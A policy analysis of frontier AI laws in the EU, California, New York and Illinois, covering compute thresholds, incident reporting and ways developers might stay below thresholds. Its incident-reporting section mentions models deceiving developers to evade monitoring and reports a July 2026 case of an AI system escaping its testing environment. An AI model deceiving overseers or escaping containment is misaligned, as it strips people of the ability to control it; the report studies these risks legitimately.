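California's law was the first of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an alert from the law firm Goodwin. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report gives the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, any general restrictions on using it, and a way to contact the company.

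More is due from a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Its report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

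- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer must also publish a frontier AI framework that describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies in response, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law requires the company to comply with its own framework, but it sets no minimum level of safety for the framework to meet and gives no official the power to block a release.

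*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains why SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose evidence about those safeguards, and lets government check their claims. The law takes this approach because companies hold much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules written too early might entrench poor practice. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

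The revenue test creates a second threshold. A new company with billions in investment but little revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and have to file only the basic report and incident reports and meet a few lesser duties. A developer whose revenue jumped from $300 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not become "large" until January 2028. But a parent company can't avoid the threshold by moving its model into a small subsidiary, because the test counts the combined revenue of all affiliates.

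### The state duties after release

Once Harrow-2 is on sale, SB 53 requires Harrow, as a large developer, to review its framework at least once a year. If Harrow makes a material change, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

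All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of the weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of the model count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this markedly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

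Suppose Tidewell's agent malfunctions and drains $40 million from its customers' bank accounts. Nobody is hurt, the loss is far below $1 billion and the agent hasn't deceived Harrow, so Harrow doesn't have to report it to California. The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to property, so Harrow might have to report the same event to the Commission.

The frontier laws don't require Tidewell to tell anyone, either. It could send a report to the California office, which accepts them from the public, but the developer's duty to report begins only when the developer discovers an incident. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it identifies incidents, but lets it decide how closely to watch its customers' traffic. According to *Trust but Verify*, one of California's remaining tasks is to get the government enough information about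 serious incidents.

A July 2026 case shows how high the threshold for reporting is. An AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems, and Representative Erin Houchin called it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the state definition, an escape that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Whether an escape meets that condition could depend on what the test was designed to provoke.

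### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced almost all of the original text with California's language. Maldonado notes that it removed the original's $100 million minimum for a model's compute costs and its coverage of distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. Removing the minimum widened the law slightly, but the law no longer covers distillation, a cheaper way to obtain much of a covered model's ability.

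The amended New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is stricter than California's in several places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. A large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the system. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements, without the legislature passing another law.

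Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to publish a framework and begin yearly audits. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result.

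Under the engrossed text, the auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules and on the quality of its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the auditor checks the developer's conduct against these rules and the developer's own framework, how closely it examines the monitoring of API customers may depend on what the developer committed to in that framework.

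One clause in the New York and Illinois texts could be read to apply to more than developers. It lets the state fine "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. But neither text defines a large frontier model, and both require only large frontier developers to file, so Tidewell probably has nothing to file.

### The four laws compared

An asterisk marks duties and penalties that apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

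| | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Trigger | Over 10²⁵ training FLOP (rebuttable), or designation | Over 10²⁶ training FLOP | Over 10²⁶ training FLOP | Over 10²⁶ training FLOP |
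| Regulated party | Provider of the model | Company that trains it | Company that trains it | Company that trains it |
| Duties before or at release | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, prepare documentation | Transparency report; framework* and risk summaries* | As California, plus disclosure statement* | As New York |
| Duties after release | Continue to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Report incidents in 15 days; review framework yearly*; report on internal use* | As California, but incidents in 72 hours | As New York, plus yearly audit* |
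| Duties on API customers and agent builders | None, unless they modify the model heavily | None | None | None |
| Enforcement | Commission: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Attorney general: up to $1 million per violation* | Attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation*; $1,000 a day for not filing* | As New York |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $600 million, while a first violation in any of the three states would carry a fine of at most $1 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and a large company may care more about its reputation than about the fine. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue faces no civil penalty in California for failing to publish a transparency report, although employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue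 it.

Complying with most of the state duties costs about the same regardless of how many customers an AI model has, so in Fowlie's economic model these duties would shift little business to exempt rivals. A developer just above 10²⁶ FLOP or $500 million in revenue has more to gain from dropping below the threshold than one with ten times as much of either. The safeguards a company promises in its framework could still add to the cost of each request, and the company chooses most of those safeguards.

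### The federal bill

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft proposed transparency, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent organisations to verify developers' claims (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). It would also have restricted state AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

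On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It calls for model cards (documents describing a model and its limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill ties coverage to how much a company invests in AI research and development. A spending test would cover well-funded companies with few sales, which face lighter requirements under the states' revenue test.

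The bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place.

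Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that states would keep the power to regulate companies that deploy AI and people who use it. A state could then write rules for agent builders even if Congress took over the rules for frontier developers. The article also raises the question of what happens if courts read "developer" broadly. Tidewell develops software with AI in it, so a broad reading might protect it from state rules without giving it any federal duties.

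The bill's prospects are unclear. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party has not settled how it will handle AI policy. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new members take office in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether any duty attaches to inference

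*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes the strongest version of the claim that legal obligations end at training. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, compares the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice for frontier AI. Ansari marks all three as "silent" on inference and concludes that none imposes obligations on it.

The claim is correct about triggers, since none of the thresholds counts the computation a model uses to answer requests, but it is too broad about duties. Article 55 covers risks from the use of a model and requires its provider to track and report serious incidents. A model can't cause an incident through its actions unless somebody runs it, so these are partly duties about inference. Developers may also have to notify the Commission before training ends, and their duties continue for as long as the model is on the market,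 whereas Ansari writes that the rules impose obligations "at the moment the training run is complete".

Only one of the three sets of rules in the comparison is binding law today. The executive order is no longer in force, and the UK code has no statute behind it. The comparison leaves out the California, New York and Illinois laws, although governors had signed all three when the paper appeared on September 10, 2026. Including them would not have changed the finding on triggers, since all three use training compute as a trigger. It would have added incident reports, regular reviews and audits, which can all cover a model in use.

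Those duties affect inference to different degrees. Incident reporting applies to a specific event, but state laws require it only after something very serious has happened. Audits can examine how a company runs its API, but they happen once a year and largely follow the company's own framework.

The requirements for continuing risk management come closest to covering everyday use of a model, but the state laws leave much to the developer. Suppose Harrow lets Harrow-2 use four times as much computation on each request, which makes it noticeably better at finding security flaws. The state laws require a new transparency report only for a "substantially modified version" of the model, and they leave each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Harrow might reasonably decide that the extra computation doesn't qualify, because the weights are the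 same.

Ansari's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. None of these laws sets specific requirements for handling individual requests to a frontier model, such as logging them or checking who sent them, and none automatically adds duties when a developer uses more computation on each request.

### Rules that depend on use

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems. These apply regardless of training compute and depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act lists uses such as choosing job applicants, grading students, judging creditworthiness, deciding who receives public benefits and keeping critical infrastructure safe. The rules also cover AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or is itself such a product, such as some medical software.

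If Tidewell sold an agent that ranked job applicants, it would be the provider of a high-risk system, even though it had trained no model. It would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, design the system to log its actions automatically and allow human oversight, and assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it. After the sale, Tidewell would have to monitor the system and report serious incidents. An employer that used the agent would have to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

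These duties would fill much of the gap for the agents they cover, but they do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

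Even then, many agents will fall outside them. Tidewell's bookkeeping agent pays bills and matches invoices, neither of which is on the list. Writing software, searching for security flaws and planning laboratory experiments aren't on it either, though an agent doing such work could be covered if it served a listed purpose. The builder of an agent that searches for security flaws could therefore have fewer duties than the builder of a much weaker system that sorts CVs. Some systems used for a listed purpose are exempt, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

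A general-purpose agent can become high-risk after its sale. If the dental practice's manager told a general office agent to rank applicants for a receptionist's job, the practice might become the provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the system's purpose. The rule makes the party that chose the use responsible, but a small business can easily overlook it, and Tidewell might never learn what its customer had done.

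Several American states have rules of this kind too. Maldonado points to laws in Colorado, Illinois and California on automated decisions about people, which deal with harms such as discrimination. She argues for keeping these laws separate from frontier laws because the two address different harms. Colorado weakened its rules in May 2026, when its governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law. The new law relies on notices to the people affected, and the privacy group EPIC said it dropped many safety and testing requirements.

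### Who and what remains uncovered

Other laws still apply to everyone, but the frontier rules leave these actors partly or wholly outside:

- Developers of models below the compute threshold, however capable the models are. The EU can designate such a model, but the states cannot. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 itself that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need another law.
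- Developers of models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which the EU covers and the states do not.
- Frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue. They owe basic reports to the states, but need not publish a framework, assess internal use for the state or hire an auditor.
- Companies that host or resell a model someone else trained. The state duties follow the company that did the training.
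- API customers and agent builders that leave the model's weights alone or modify them only lightly. New York's law lets a large developer argue that another party was responsible for a disaster, and that party could be Tidewell, but it gives Tidewell nothing to do beforehand.
- End users, apart from those who deploy a high-risk system in the EU once those duties begin.

Some activities remain uncovered even when the model and its developer are covered:

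- Spending more computation on each request, unless the developer treats the change as a substantial modification or it alters the risks the developer must manage.
- Selling API access without checking who the customers are or logging what they ask for. A developer may have to do these things if its own framework promises them, or if it needs them to reduce systemic risk under the AI Act.
- Giving an agent new tools, a longer memory or permission to act without approval, when its builder is not the model's developer and its purpose is not on the EU's high-risk list.
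- Causing harm through an agent that falls short of the state definition of a critical safety incident. The developer owes the states no report of a $40 million theft, and the agent's builder would owe none under these laws even if the loss were $4 billion.

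## Reaching high capability below the training threshold

A developer that stops just below a compute threshold saves the cost of complying but gives up whatever the extra training would have earned.

Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, expects every tenfold increase in training compute to be worth $200 million after paying for the computation. Real returns won't be this regular, but scaling laws have roughly this shape, since each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute already used. Harrow should then stop at the threshold if

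**compliance cost > $200 million × log₁₀(planned compute ÷ threshold)**

If Harrow had planned a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, stopping at the 10²⁶ threshold would cost it about $60 million. If it had planned 10²⁷, stopping at the threshold would cost $200 million. With a compliance cost of $20 million, Harrow would stop only if it had planned less than about 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so avoidance saves money mainly when the planned run is just above the threshold.

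The threshold affects a wider range of planned training runs at companies that gain less from scale. If a tenfold increase were worth only $40 million to a smaller developer, the same $20 million would make it stop below the threshold even if it had planned 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The state laws offset some of this by placing lighter duties on companies with less revenue. A company that has already trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer" under these laws whatever it trains next, so keeping its next model below the threshold avoids only the duties tied to that model, such as the transparency report.

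Training-compute thresholds are based on the assumption that less training compute means a less capable model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes techniques that weaken this link: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a model, and using more computation for each answer. The last technique shifts computation from training to use. The others concern how a developer produces the model and which computation a regulator counts.

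### Fine-tuning in place of a larger run

Suppose Harrow has a model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would bring Harrow under the American laws. It could instead continue training the old model on general text with another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is the same, but each run is below the threshold, so a rule applied to each run separately would not cover the resulting model.

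Pistillo and Villalobos found that the revoked executive order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would not have covered Harrow's model.

One proposal is to count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Its proponents argue that counting all fine-tuning would be impractical because ordinary fine-tuning is extremely common and usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

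The 15% comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model's measured prediction error varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a 2% fall to be confident that the model has improved. Under the scaling law, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, a 14.4% increase, which they round up to 15%. For a model at the American threshold, the extra training would cost about $15 million, so the rule would not affect hobbyists and university laboratories.

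But a 2% fall in prediction error doesn't measure the change in dangerous abilities, and small amounts of fine-tuning sometimes matter a great deal. Pistillo and Villalobos's rule would ignore a method they cite themselves, which sharply improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

California's SB 53 has a simpler rule, which counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. Harrow's two runs would therefore add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model would be covered. The AI Act also adds the runs together, so a developer gains little from splitting up its own model's training.

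Counting only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler prefer, would reopen the gap. They considered fine-tuning compute too small to matter because it usually added about 1% to pre-training compute and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Those figures date from 2024 and would not hold for a developer that used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training.

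### Building a new model from an old one

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" without repeating the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos group it with two reinforcement learning methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, in which a previously trained system helps a new one learn faster. In one kickstarting experiment, the new system needed only about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch.

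They conclude that reusing a model can cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by up to about a factor of ten. The evidence is uneven, and this estimate is at the high end. In the distillation experiment they plot, the best student models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Several of their other examples compare model sizes rather than compute, and they acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings.

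A distilled model's apparent training compute depends heavily on the counting method. Suppose Harrow uses its 600-billion-parameter model, Harrow-2, to write 5 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 200-billion-parameter student from scratch on that text.

| What the regulator counts | Total for the student | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the states' 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
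| Also generating the text | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Also training Harrow-2 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate artificial data toward the training total, so the student is above the European threshold. The European Commission also reads the word "model" broadly, citing distillation as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It treats anything the same provider develops from a large pre-training run as a continuation of the original model. On that reading, the student is another version of Harrow-2, and the same duties apply. Pistillo and Villalobos, who wrote before the Commission's guidelines came out, concluded that the Act did not address model reuse.

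The state laws seem to leave more room. California counts later modifications to a model, but a student trained from scratch has its own weights and arguably isn't a modification of its teacher. New York dropped its explicit coverage of distilled models when it amended its law. So Harrow could probably release the student without a transparency report.

Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. They call the teacher an "incognito" model and think the plan's success would depend on whether authorities check for unreleased models. Under SB 53, the plan would let Harrow avoid only the duties attached to releasing the student. Training the teacher would already make Harrow a frontier developer, and as a large one it would still have to report on internal use. Concealing the teacher would be evasion.

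One of their proposed fixes is to cover the student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, however little compute the student used. In Harrow's case, this would close the gap in the state laws. It is harder to apply when the teacher belongs to someone else, such as when a company trains on a rival's outputs without permission, because the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher used.

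The other fix is to divide the threshold by the factor by which reuse cuts training compute. If reuse cuts compute tenfold, models built through reuse would be covered from 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU. Pistillo and Villalobos thought this manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2024. They also noted that distillation takes so little compute that this number could grow quickly.

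### Expanding a model

A developer can also add new, untrained parameters to a finished model and continue training. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76% of training compute. The 76% figure comes from an image model, and the same study found savings of 39% and 60% for two language models.

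If a rule counted the original training and the expansion separately, expansion would create the same gap as fine-tuning. Counting them together closes that gap, but the finished model may still be as capable as one that used twice the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU, or to 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴ to allow for the largest compute savings.

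It is less clear that this kind of saving encourages avoidance. Suppose expansion lets Harrow reach a given ability with half the compute. Harrow could stay at the line by training with 10²⁶ FLOP and get a model as capable as one that would otherwise take 2 × 10²⁶. But it could also train with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and get the equivalent of 4 × 10²⁶. Stopping at the line still means giving up a doubling, worth about $60 million in the earlier example. A more efficient technique makes every model below the line more capable, but it doesn't reduce what the developer gives up by stopping there. Moving computation to where the regulator doesn't count it does reduce that loss, because the developer keeps the benefit of that computation.

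Separate thresholds for each technique would also be difficult to administer. A regulator would have to find out which techniques a developer had used and decide how much compute each had saved. Heim and Koessler raise a similar problem with "effective compute", a measure that adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it, the result depends on which performance test they choose, and an outsider may need confidential details to check it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now.

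### When another company modifies the model

Under a separate EU test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May described this test, and the European Commission's guidelines confirm it. The Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

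The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It says that few modifications reach a third now, but expects more to do so in future.

A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version. Its documentation only needs to cover the modification.

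The limit changes if the company modifying a model doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the limit then becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If Tidewell, the invented bookkeeping firm, modified Harrow-2, the ordinary limit would be 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Harrow kept its total secret and Tidewell couldn't estimate it, the limit would be 18 times lower.

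The rule leaves a small gap just above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. Under the compute criteria, neither has the systemic-risk duties, although a single company doing all the training would. Splitting the training this way can avoid those duties only up to a total of about 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

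The two companies could not simply arrange this between themselves, because the Commission counts work done on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own. It can also designate the resulting model as posing a systemic risk.

California's cumulative count raises the opposite problem because it includes the compute used to train the original model. If Tidewell lightly fine-tuned a published model that had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its total would already exceed the threshold. A court might then have to decide whether Tidewell had "trained" a frontier model.

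### How many models exceed each threshold

Public counts are incomplete and go out of date quickly. The EU's lowest threshold is 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose. The research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models and another 126 possible ones, according to The Stack's article on the Commission's guidelines, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

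Using Epoch's database, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of December 2024, and none known to be above 10²⁶. Grok 3 crossed 10²⁶ two months later, and Maldonado cites an Epoch projection that many more models will follow.

Some very capable models fall below one or both training thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives Epoch's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at its release in August 2025. That is well above the European threshold but a third below the American one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which is below both thresholds. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is more than six times as high, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

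It is harder to tell which of the strongest 2026 models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, because the laws that depend on training compute don't require developers to publish it. SB 53's transparency report doesn't have to include the figure, and the AI Act requires developers to report it to the Commission but not to the public.

### Avoidance or ordinary efficiency

Developers may build a capable model below a compute threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball points out that companies already try to use less compute because it costs money. He contrasts compute thresholds with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank grows. Those rules work against a bank's wish to grow, whereas a compute threshold adds to developers' existing wish to cut compute. Start-ups and academics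 can't afford much compute, Chinese companies face American export controls on chips, and even a small gain in efficiency can save the largest companies millions of dollars.

GPT-5 shows that it would be misleading to infer a developer's motive from a model's total training compute. When OpenAI released it, President Trump had already revoked the executive order and Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, so no American compute threshold was in force. OpenAI might have been anticipating the state bills, but a developer that wanted only to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP would have had good reason to train closer to that limit. GPT-5 also exceeded the EU threshold, which was in force, by more than six times.

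Pistillo and Villalobos name no developer that used any of these techniques to escape a law. Ball and Maldonado both criticise thresholds, and such an example would have supported their criticism, but neither gives one. These sources document an incentive to avoid the rules and, in some cases, a gap in them. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, since a company could choose the size of a run without leaving any public trace.

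Bunching would be hard to detect. In the example with a $20 million compliance cost, only developers planning runs between 1 × 10²⁶ and 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP would stop at the threshold, and few companies train models that large in any year. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, which is wider than that range. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the EU, the revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary scheme all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check that the totals are right or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A developer could also hide a run by dividing it among many small sites, as Rahman models in detail, but this would be evasion rather than arbitrage because the total would still exceed the threshold.

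### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics have a more basic objection to thresholds than loopholes. Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, argues in a 2024 essay that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that a model's capabilities are a poor guide to how much harm it will cause. The AI company Cohere summarised the essay in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

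Cohere argues that better data, post-training and new model designs can each improve a model's abilities without more training compute. It gives examples of small models outperforming much larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beating Falcon with 180 billion. It says a model's potential for harm depends on its training data, the setting in which people use it and its developer's safety work. It warns that thresholds could lead developers to game the compute figure instead of reducing risk.

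The comparisons between small and large models are weaker evidence than they seem. They are based on parameter counts, whereas the legal thresholds are set in operations, and training a small model on a lot of text can take as much compute as training a larger one on less. The small models are also newer, so they show that developers learned to build capable models with fewer resources. That is a good reason to revise a threshold, but it doesn't show that compute makes little difference among models built at the same time with similar methods.

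Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds. They say compute predicts a model's error, which predicts its abilities, which predict the danger, though they accept that each prediction is imprecise. But they argue that a first filter can be crude as long as the duties it triggers are light and provisional, so that a developer whose model turns out to be harmless can drop its precautions.

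They also think that compute is harder to game than the alternatives. With a given design and training method, using less compute makes the model less capable, which also reduces the risk. If a law relied on test scores instead, a developer could train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the dangerous ability. The argument is strongest when regulators count all relevant computation, but relying on compute would not stop Harrow from distilling Harrow-2 into a student model below the state threshold.

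Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators set the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten, to account for improvements made after pre-training. They cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute. In 2024 they did not expect these gains to let a model catch up with one that had orders of magnitude more pre-training compute.

Ball objects that regulators have no good way to update a threshold. If they raise it as the largest models grow, it will cover only the biggest companies, which in his view already test their models seriously. Smaller companies will soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If regulators keep the threshold fixed, it will eventually cover much of the industry. He prefers adapting existing law and developing voluntary testing standards.

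Heim and Koessler see the same dilemma. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but also a reason to raise it, because more small companies can then train models that cross it. They suggest that regulators reconsider the threshold at least every couple of months. They don't share Ball's confidence in the largest companies, and think governments may want to verify what those companies report about their own tests.

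In practice, Ball disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than the titles of their papers suggest. He would accept reporting requirements for the largest training runs, and most of the duties in SB 53 are reporting requirements. Their disagreement is over whether crossing a threshold should also lead to mandatory testing and safeguards.

A training threshold works better as a first filter for harmless models above it than for dangerous models below it. In the EU, the developer of a harmless large model can rebut the presumption against it. A dangerous small model gets a closer look only if the Commission or its scientific panel, which can alert the Commission, happens to notice it. Under the current criteria, a developer that trains a new model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, however capable the model is.

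## Replacing training compute with inference compute

A model that stays below a compute threshold can still improve after training, because whoever runs it can use more computation on each answer without adding to the training total. Developers were using this technique, called inference scaling, before the duties in any of the frontier laws took effect.

### How extra inference improves an answer

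OpenAI drew wide attention to the technique in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's chart of o1's results on a hard mathematics test. The score rose with more reinforcement learning during training, and also with more computation on each problem once the model was finished.

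Longer reasoning is a sequential method, in which each step builds on the last. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) suggests several reasons why it works. A model can't complete a task that needs 20 steps in only five, and with room to reason it can break a hard problem into easier ones.

The parallel method is to attempt the same problem many times and then select an answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *k* attempts

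**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about an even chance of solving it at least once in 14 attempts, and a 99.4% chance in 100. But a correct answer among many wrong ones is useful only if there is a way to identify it. Software can run a program against tests or check a formal proof, so coding and mathematics gain the most from repeated attempts.

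A system that can't reliably check its answers can take a vote and return the most common one, but this can lower accuracy. Suppose a model faces two problems, each with one tempting wrong answer, and gets the first right 80% of the time and the second 30%. It averages 55% with a single attempt at each. With ten attempts at each and a perfect checker, its average rises to about 99%. With a vote over a very large number of attempts, it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so its average falls to 50%.

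A given model also never solves some problems, however often it tries. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues allowed for a share of such problems when they fitted curves to several open models' results on a mathematics test, and they found many more that the models solved only rarely. The first extra attempts solve the easier problems, and each further gain requires multiplying the number of attempts already made.

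### How much training it replaces

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually improves performance as much as using 100 times the training compute. Beyond that, they find that performance usually stops improving, except in mathematics and coding.

| Estimate | Increase in inference | Equivalent increase in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
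| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ord, October 2025 | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
| Forethought, February 2025 | 10 times | About 5 times |

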